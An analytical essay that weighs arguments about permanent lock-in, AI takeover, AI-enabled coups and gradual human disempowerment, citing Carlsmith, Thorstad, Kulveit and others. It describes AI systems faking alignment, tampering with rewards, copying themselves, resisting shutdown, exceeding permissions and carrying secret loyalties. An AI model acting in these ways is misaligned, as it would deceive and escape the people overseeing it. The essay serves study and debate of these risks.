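They assume that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance over human rivals. A labor strike could not harm it, because AGI systems would do all the essential work, and its army would have no reason to defect. Opponents would have to attack it, and it could watch for that. At the extreme, it could assign one AGI to observe each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about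 $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output at the time. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $20 trillion a year after two decades, and AGI would probably make the world much richer.

Less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring enough force to threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

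Finnveden and colleagues name some limits that even a dominant institution could not overcome. Complex life on Earth will die out in one or two billion years as the Sun changes, so the institution would have to spread to other star systems by then. It might meet an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself. Eventually it would run out of usable resources, and some unforeseen physical event might disrupt the whole universe first. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue". In models that Finnveden and colleagues cite, first contact is also billions of years away. This objection counts against claims that lock-in could last trillions of years, but not against claims that it could last millions.

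### Competition between societies

Hanson's more damaging objection is that immortality is not enough to achieve dominance, since immortal beings can compete with one another. He notes that until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. The only scenario he considers remotely capable of producing a takeover is "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, and he is sceptical of it. This objection does not refute Finnveden and colleagues, whose result is conditional on dominance, but it could make that result irrelevant in practice.

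In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky examines his own case that this century may be the most important in history, and largely accepts this criticism. He thinks technology could remove ageing, generational change, natural disruption and the limits on what governments can monitor. Military competition between societies seems harder to remove. He suggests it might end if the first developer of advanced AI turned a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

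Even continued competition could make the future predictable. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy filled by the most productive and aggressive digital beings, who do little except compete for resources. Nobody would have chosen this outcome. It would come about because rivals without those traits lost. Keeping the future open might therefore require protecting it from unrestrained competition as well as from dictators.

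Hanson agrees that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he expects this to happen much sooner if central powers regulate competition. He therefore opposes MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might spend centuries reflecting on its values before taking irreversible steps. An authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long would also be well placed to lock in its own values.

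### Further ways for values to persist

Some of the mechanisms in MacAskill's essay would not require a single ruler. Two countries could each build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. Space settlement could also preserve a balance of power. MacAskill estimates that the Sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems were easy to defend, whoever claimed them first could keep them. Auctioning them would favour whoever was richest at the time.

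MacAskill acknowledges that defensive advantages on Earth, such as castles and trenches, have always been temporary. The advantage in space would last only if it survived until technological maturity, when civilisation has discovered every major technology. Even with secure borders, the owners of a star system could change their minds or trade it away. MacAskill claims only that the eventual distribution of space would depend heavily on the initial one, which is weaker than full lock-in.

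Concentrated power would remove a dictator's rivals and the need to defend his views against criticism, making him less likely to reconsider them. Immortality could then keep him in charge. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But the copies might quarrel over which of them should rule, a problem Finnveden and colleagues raise about brain emulations in general.

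Historical evidence is mixed on whether longer lives would make dictatorships much more stable. According to Finnveden and colleagues, an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. They also report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right if most dictators fall to coups and defeats, while the few durable regimes change mainly when a leader dies. Immortality would then matter most to regimes that were already secure against coups and defeats.

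Rulers who could choose the values of new beings, whether AI systems or children, could create a population that sincerely supported them. MacAskill points out that such a regime would not need surveillance. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if each generation designed the next to share its morality. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it could end once people can design their successors.

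People might also be able to rewrite their own minds. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to make themselves permanently abhor whatever their community condemned. Some changes would be self-sustaining, such as a desire to obey a particular teacher and to keep that desire. Rewriting minds in these ways would affect the long-term future only if the people who did it held power for a very long time.

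Designing new minds and rewriting existing ones both require the ability to give a mind precise values that do not change afterward, as does Finnveden and colleagues' institution. MacAskill's list therefore offers less independent support than its length suggests, because several of the mechanisms would fail together if drift is harder to prevent than he and Finnveden's team expect. Space settlement and defensive advantage would be less affected.

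### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storage, disasters and rivals are solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift because they cannot rule out every source of change, though they know of no convincing objection to complete stability. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they would put the probability at at least 20%.

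A society able to lock itself in might choose not to. Karnofsky argues that lock-in nonetheless becomes more likely over time, since a society that rejects it can change its mind later, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to impose it permanently. If the annual chance of lock-in stayed at 0.1%, the cumulative chance would reach 63% after a thousand years and 99% after five thousand. This argument assumes that the annual chance doesn't fall too quickly. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 18%. But safeguards that kept reducing the risk at that rate would themselves have to be extraordinarily stable.

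Karnofsky calls his treatment of lock-in underdeveloped and says he is far from confident in it. He does not think his wider argument about this century depends on it. He argues that even if nothing became permanent, people alive now could have the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by digital people or AI.

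## The argument that humans could permanently lose control to AI

Finnveden and colleagues consider a lasting institution that people build on purpose, whereas in an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world without anyone intending it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, breaks the case for fearing this into six premises and gives each a probability. Critics were still arguing over the premises in 2026.

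Carlsmith worries that an AI system that plans, and that needs power to carry out its plans, would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not spread on purpose. A pathogen is closer to contamination in this respect, because it can evolve but cannot plan how to get around a quarantine.

### Six premises and a 5% estimate

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably accurately what the system would achieve by gaining power over humans. Carlsmith calls systems with all three properties APS systems.

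Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
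| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Their disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six premises. He is unsure of the figure, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would be enough to cause a change of that size.

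A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader thought was far too high. But 35 of those 95 percentage points come from the chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by then. If building them does become feasible, Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 8%.

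Splitting an argument into many premises can also make the final probability too low. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the product. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while four give 41%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. The 40% for the fifth premise, for example, applies to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and every earlier safeguard has failed.

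The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a shorter version of the argument, which concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that humanity will be able to build AI capable of this, that somebody will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. He doesn't argue separately that it would succeed, because he counts an AI as capable only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Disempowerment usually means that humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them, but Dung also includes extinction, which he thinks is the most likely form.

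Dung assigns no probabilities and invites readers to supply their own. His argument looks simpler than Carlsmith's, but its first premise already includes the struggle between humans and AI, which Carlsmith leaves to the end. To accept that premise, readers must believe that future AI would defeat humans equipped with all their own technology, including other AI. Dung supports it mainly by arguing that humans dominate other mammals because of their superior minds. Carlsmith finds such comparisons suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

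### Whether anyone would build such systems

Sceptics about the first premise have argued that today's methods lack something essential, such as an understanding of causes or the ability to learn from little data. Dung replies that language models already have versions of most of these abilities, and that nobody has identified an important one that does not improve as models grow. The test results of 2026 weaken the objection further but do not fully settle the matter, since a high score on a test of operating a computer does not show that a system could outperform the best human strategists. Dung also concedes that a disaster such as nuclear war could stop technological progress before anyone built AI of this kind.

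The second premise would be false if planning were unnecessary. Companies might do most valuable work with collections of specialised tools, none of which pursues goals in the wider world. Carlsmith's 20% doubt comes mainly from this possibility. The market has since moved towards systems that do pursue such goals. Anthropic advertises how well its models operate a computer, and OpenAI tests whether its models stay within their permissions on difficult tasks, which would hardly be a concern for a tool that only answers queries.

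Carlsmith argues that people could have an incentive to build AI that could take away their own power, and illustrates this with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their users, and behave well in the laboratory. In this example, some governments and firms would use them despite the danger, and those that refused would fall behind. Dung adds that developers will disagree about the risk, so the least worried can go ahead in good faith.

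Countries have sometimes held back from dangerous technologies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Dung thinks holding back from AI will be harder. Only states can afford a nuclear programme, and nuclear weapons add little to economic growth. Computing power gets cheaper and algorithms leak, so more and more groups will be able to build whatever the leading companies can build first. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last for a century, but a weaker reason to expect one to fail while only a few companies are at the frontier.

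### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Many people expect a very intelligent machine to see that harming humanity is wrong, but under this thesis intelligence does not guarantee that. In Carlsmith's example, a system built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, rather than start trying to win.

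One objection is that people learn moral reasoning together with their other abilities, so a machine that learned as much as we do might also acquire decent values. Dung accepts that advanced AI may reason about ethics better than humans, and perhaps write better ethics papers, but he denies that it would therefore care about acting ethically. Current training methods can make a system excellent at pursuing an arbitrary score in a video game, which suggests that a system's skill does not determine its goals.

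Carlsmith notes that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and that the systems people actually train could still tend strongly towards acceptable goals. The thesis removes one reason for confidence, but it does not show that dangerous goals are likely.

### Power as a means to other ends

Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Carlsmith lists five that Bostrom identified: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. A system that noticed that people could switch it off, or that they control something it needs, would have a reason to seek power even if it did not hate people or value power for its own sake.

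OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team any reward for controlling objects. The hiders learned to build shelters by locking blocks in place. The seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. The agents in this game learned to control objects because it helped them earn rewards. But OpenAI wasn't training them to leave the objects alone, as a developer worried about power-seeking presumably would.

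People care about survival and money, but not all of them try to rule the world. Carlsmith thinks this has more to do with their circumstances than their nature. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though they will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. An AI system much more capable than the people and systems around it might be able to gain great power with as little effort.

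*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the most careful criticism of this step. The argument for takeover requires that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but its defenders mostly argue for the weaker claim that power would help those agents achieve their goals. An agent might not pursue something that would help it, or might pursue it only to a limited extent. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

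An agent with unusual goals can also pursue them lawfully, through trade and compromise, and it would often lose more by fighting. This is reassuring only if the agent and those who might resist it are roughly equal in strength. The more powerful an AI system was than everyone who might resist it, the less it would gain by compromising.

According to Thorstad, misalignment matters to the argument only if it is extreme. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that concern.

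Training does produce strange goals. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Another system was meant to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top surface and turned the brick on its end instead. A third, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these are simple systems with a poor grasp of their instructions, and that no known case comes close to the scale the argument requires.

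He also tried an old thought experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. He told it to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models, unlike the tomato agent, understand what people want from such an instruction, but poor evidence of how a model would act when it had something to gain, because a system that merely knew the right answer would give the same reply.

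### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which treats power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. In their model, an agent in state *s* has

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V* is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, R is the reward for *s*, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The theorem shows, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a position with more options gives the agent at least as much power as one with fewer.

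A simple case shows why this seems relevant to shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places it can move freely between. The agent is patient, so it goes to whichever of the three states it ranks highest. If every ranking is equally likely, it will choose to shut down one time in three. With 99 places in the room, it will do so one time in a hundred.

In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a thousand harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it only counts sheep. By the same counting of states, the agent will now retire to this "Dreamland" 91% of the time. If that prediction is right, the problem has an easy solution. If the agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original result loses its force too.

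He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were rearranged. We could learn something about real systems from the counting if developers chose goals at random, but they do not. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

I find no reply to these objections in the theorem itself, so the case for power-seeking has to rest on the informal argument. Carlsmith's version is narrower than the one Thorstad attacks, because it applies only to systems that already plan in pursuit of bad goals. Developers could try to train such a system never to consider plans that involve seizing power. The system would then have to repeatedly overlook something useful that it was able to see, which Carlsmith calls a "delicate dance". He also says this part of the argument is one of the places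 where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 recent studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The paper concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

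Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. In several experiments, models pretended to share their trainers' aims or schemed against their instructions, though it is unclear whether they were pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern suggested by the set-up. Two studies found evidence of reward hacking, in which a system games its score. In one of them, models went from simple gaming to tampering with the reward itself. The tampering was rare, but standard countermeasures did not stop it. Two studies disagreed on whether models can copy themselves without help. The best study of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, found evidence against it.

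None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a responsible researcher cannot let a system actually try to escape. Their sample probably leans towards striking positive results, which makes their cautious verdict more convincing, but the sample covers only models released up to mid-2025. OpenAI's permissions test of GPT-5.6 Sol is more recent, but exceeding a permission to finish a task falls short of seeking power.

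In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the target was a real organisation, the incident bears directly on the complaint about artificial settings. It shows that agents can get out of a test and into other people's systems, and that a leading developer can fail to prevent it. It is much weaker evidence about motive. Agents may break in because it helps with their current task, which fits the mild form of instrumental convergence and does not require any wish for lasting power.

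Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that breaks into another company arguably meets that description while the episode lasts. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The incident does not meet this stricter definition, because OpenAI was releasing new models within two months.

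Loss of control in this strict sense therefore remains hypothetical, as it was in the report's 2026 edition. The incident is mainly evidence for the third premise of Carlsmith's argument, because a capable company with every reason to avoid embarrassment was running agents whose behaviour it could not fully predict. The damage was far below the trillion dollars specified in the fourth premise.

### Switching it off

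The obvious response to a misbehaving AI system is to switch it off, and early on this will often work. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that shuts down a system after noticing it trying to open a Bitcoin wallet. He calls such episodes "warning shots" and expects many of them before any catastrophe. They could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents turned several countries against nuclear power, and most of the world has avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

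Being able to switch off an AI system only helps if people know when to do it, and a system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well until switching it off no longer worked. Training can make this worse. Punishing a system for lying may teach it not to lie, or it may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. Visible failures could therefore become rarer as systems improve, and people might conclude that they had solved the problem.

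An AI system might also copy itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Removing it could then mean shutting down the internet or destroying a large part of the world's hardware. People might hesitate to remove it if hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on it.

Some argue that an AI system trying to take over would resist being shut down. As Thorstad points out, this answers people who think we could switch the system off, but it is not evidence that the system would try to take over in the first place.

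Even people who understand a danger may not act on it. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about the problem in the 1980s, but emissions continued. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be quicker and easier to trace. A trillion dollars of damage would also get more attention than a calculation. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but a sixteenth of one estimate he cites of COVID-19's cost to the United States. Governments did respond to COVID-19, at enormous expense and not always well, which makes it hard to say whether the 40% estimate for the fifth premise is too high or too low. Superforecasters, who have outstanding track records on short-range questions, later put it at 5%.

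### Whether a takeover would last

Carlsmith's fifth premise combines the claim that AI systems disempower nearly everyone with the claim that the disempowerment is permanent. Suppose his 40% is the product of a 50% chance of disempowerment and an 80% chance that it lasts. Lowering the second number to 50% would reduce the total risk from 5.1% to 3.2%, and lowering it to 10% would reduce the total to 0.6%. A reader can therefore think takeover is quite likely without thinking the same of existential catastrophe.

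AI's dependence on human labour is the best reason to expect that people could regain control. Computers need electricity, spare parts and chips from factories that cost billions of dollars, and at present people run all of these. AI systems that took power while this was still true would need workers who could strike or sabotage them. They could respond by paying, deceiving or threatening people, as human rulers do. They would also need people less as more factories and power stations became fully automatic. A takeover is therefore more likely to last if it happens after people have handed over most of this work for their own reasons.

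Competition among AI systems could give humans a second way to regain control. A misaligned system would face defenders with their own AI, and perhaps other misaligned systems with different goals. But this competition protects humans only if at least one strong competitor aims to protect them. Carlsmith draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or country rules it. The rival systems might also cooperate against humans.

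Humans could also reach a settlement in which they share power with AI systems they cannot remove. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, because systems with long-term goals that had already seized some power would have the motive and the opportunity to take more.

Even a small yearly chance of regaining control adds up over time, so disempowerment is permanent only if something removes that chance. Extinction removes it immediately. If extinction is the most likely outcome, as Dung claims, permanence needs little further argument, but one still has to explain why AI systems would kill everyone. Carlsmith suggests that people would be in danger if they threatened a system's plans or competed with it for resources, and that the danger might be greatest while humans could still fight back.

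If humans survived an AI takeover, the AI systems would have to keep them out of power indefinitely. To do that, the systems would have to align their successors, which humans had failed to do with the systems themselves. The AI systems might do better because they would be more capable and under less pressure, but nobody has shown that they would. On present evidence, I think a takeover that leaves many people alive is the hardest kind to confidently call permanent.

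### Whether it would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith gives the last premise a 95% probability but says he has not thought about it very much. Superforecasters put it at 40%. Using their figure instead of his would cut the final estimate by more than half.

The premise could fail if the AI systems that replaced us made good use of the future. They might converge on sound values, lead happy lives, or inherit enough of our aims to preserve much of what we care about. Carlsmith does not expect intelligence alone to lead them to the right values, and notes that strategic, intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. Still, some AI systems might deserve moral concern, and sharing power with them could turn out to be the right choice. Carlsmith does not claim that people have a right to rule any AI they build, but he objects to having the choice to share power forced on humanity before it understands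 what is at stake.

### Losing control without an AI gaining it

The argument so far has treated control as something that passes from one party to another. Barrett and colleagues report one version of this, "control inversion", in which AI comes to control the people who were meant to control it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that control is something transferred between parties. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a society could have obedient AI systems and still lack control because it fails to get what it wants.

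On this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Automated systems might disrupt the food supply so badly that people could no longer reliably feed themselves, even if none of those systems had a plan or benefited. People might also lose the ability to agree on goals. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause losses of control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

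Others keep to the older question of whether people can constrain the AI itself. Uuk and colleagues, for example, restrict their review to systems that actively resist correction, because these would be hardest to recover from. Some writers reject the terms of the debate. One argues that humans never had control and so cannot lose it, and another argues that control over others is not always good, since slavery is a form of it.

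The wider definition covers more of what could go wrong, but it also includes much less serious events. A failure of the food supply could kill a great many people, but the survivors would be in roughly the same position as survivors of a pandemic. They would face a broken system and no adversary, and they could start to repair it. Chin and colleagues are right that humans can lose control in this way. The loss would be permanent only if something kept preventing the repair, whether an AI system with aims of its own, a human group that profited from the new arrangement, or a dependence so deep that people no longer knew how to manage without the machines.

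## Lock-in through concentrated human power or gradual loss of influence

Humans could lose control of the future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A small group might use obedient AI to seize a state and keep it. Or companies, governments and ordinary people might each hand work over to AI for sensible reasons, until nobody had much influence over the economy, culture or government they lived under. Solving the alignment problem would not prevent a coup, and it might help the plotters, who need AI they can trust. Researchers disagree about whether it would prevent the gradual loss of influence.

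### Seizing power with loyal AI

Dictators depend on other people to guard the palace, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence, because a leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines instead of having to win them over.

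They describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A president or chief executive could openly demand AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys, and if those systems helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a handful of people could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons.

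*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how relying on human police and soldiers restrains a government. The government cannot badly mistreat the population its soldiers come from without risking that those soldiers will overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. Automating the police and the army would weaken both restraints.

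Someone planning a coup with AI would still need machines that can hold buildings and patrol streets. Today's armies consist mostly of people, so the plotter would have to wait until governments had automated much of their forces, or find a way to win without such machines. Opponents would have AI too, so a coup is most likely to succeed if one faction's systems are well ahead of everyone else's, or if a country's armed forces all rely on one supplier whose systems nobody has properly inspected.

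AI systems used in a coup might also turn against the person who planned it. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. An attempted coup would then make it easier for misaligned systems to take power themselves.

### Which causes of collapse AI would remove

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about permanent dictatorship well before modern AI. Writing for Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian states had been short-lived only by luck, and whether later ones could learn from their mistakes. He thought that to last, such states need successors who still believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, they must either let potential successors learn about the outside world, which tends to demoralise them, or fall behind. Caplan therefore feared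 any technology that solved the succession problem and any move towards world government. He returned to the subject in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that also covers biological weapons and AI.

AI could keep a ruler or his views available after his death. It could also ease Caplan's dilemma, because a regime could use AI systems to study foreign technology while keeping its future leaders away from foreign ideas. But many dictators fall for reasons other than succession, and in those cases loyalty matters more.

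Loyal AI would remove defection more directly than any other cause of a dictatorship's collapse. Popular revolt may have been a weaker check than people think. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), Caplan argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimates the threat of revolution when he claims that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. If Caplan is right, surveilling ordinary citizens would add less to a dictator's security than replacing the officers who might refuse to fire on them.

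Loyal AI would not by itself remove foreign rivals. Building on Caplan's work, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that another government can overthrow a totalitarian regime or show its subjects that a freer society works, and that a global regime would face neither threat. The writer still puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far less than 50%, even if a world government already existed. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then end outside competition, internal resistance and social change. A summary of the profile, *Stable totalitarianism*, describes this as a path with several unlikely steps.

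Foreign rivals could prevent lock-in even if AI removed a regime's internal threats. Suppose that each year a regime has a 1.5% chance of falling because its leader dies, 1.5% because its own forces desert it, and 1% because of foreign enemies. At a total risk of about 4% a year, it has an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI removes the first two causes, the risk falls to 1% and the regime has an even chance of lasting 69 years. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but far too short for lock-in. A coup in one country would threaten the long-term future mainly if the country was already far ahead of the rest of the world, or if the new rulers used those decades to gain such a lead.

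### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people partly because they depend on people to function. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. For example, a government that lets its workers starve will soon have no economy to tax. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it, and it would disappear if AI did the work.

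Money now circulates mostly among people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others, but AI might do the new tasks as well. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for AI. People would stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, which would make replacing workers even more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a future, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

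In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of the economy. Suppose people direct 95% of all spending and AI systems direct 5%. If the part people direct grows by 3% a year and the rest by 20%, after 30 years people will spend about 2.4 times as much as before but direct only 16% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, by managing AI's integration into society and making sure people's needs are met.

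Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas spread through people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would usually die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to stories and arguments, so an idea that spread among machines could survive however much it harmed humans. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. It did little harm, and developers now usually adjust their products to suppress it, so people can correct cultural drift at least when it is conspicuous and commercially damaging.

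States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens more easily because it does not need their taxes. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country, whereas an automated state would not need its citizens for this. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand. Elections could then continue, but politicians would mostly approve what the AI had prepared.

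Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another shifts the burden between them. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would come to depend on the state for their living at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

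### Damage that accumulates until something breaks

Gradual disempowerment could happen without a collapse, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slow process that ends in one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes a catastrophe, with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe spreads from a single source to almost every part of society, and nothing can slow it. In an accumulative catastrophe, separate AI systems disrupt markets, politics or public trust, and the disruptions make one another worse. Society becomes less able to recover from each new shock, until a modest one is enough to cause irreversible collapse.

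She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake news and videos have made public debate almost impossible, and AI has helped small laboratories develop dangerous pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

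Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but it does not show that it would be permanent. Economies recovered from COVID-19, and in her scenario no ruler or machine is left to stop the survivors from rebuilding. Her scenario better supports the weaker version of her thesis that she also offers, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential.

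### Who would lose power

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly accept that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but doubt that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies could lose power unless their AI was misaligned. He expects influence to concentrate among officials, executives and owners, and he worries more about coups because they would concentrate it further.

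A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar objection. A co-author replies that he can imagine serious disempowerment without a takeover, even if none of the critic's assumptions about the world fully breaks down. He expects trouble to start with legal rights for AI systems. Still unconvinced, the critic asks for a concrete story in which each step is plausible. The critic wants to know why, if everyone was starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods, no politician would win an election by promising to stop, and how the shareholders lost their money.

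Leaders could lose power to AI that never disobeyed if it served an institution rather than the person at its head. A ruler can keep formal power after losing real power. In Britain, officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. However, British kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Parliament fought a civil war against one king, executed him, and later drove out another. Today's leaders might also fight to keep their power if they noticed they were losing it, and they would have AI to warn them.

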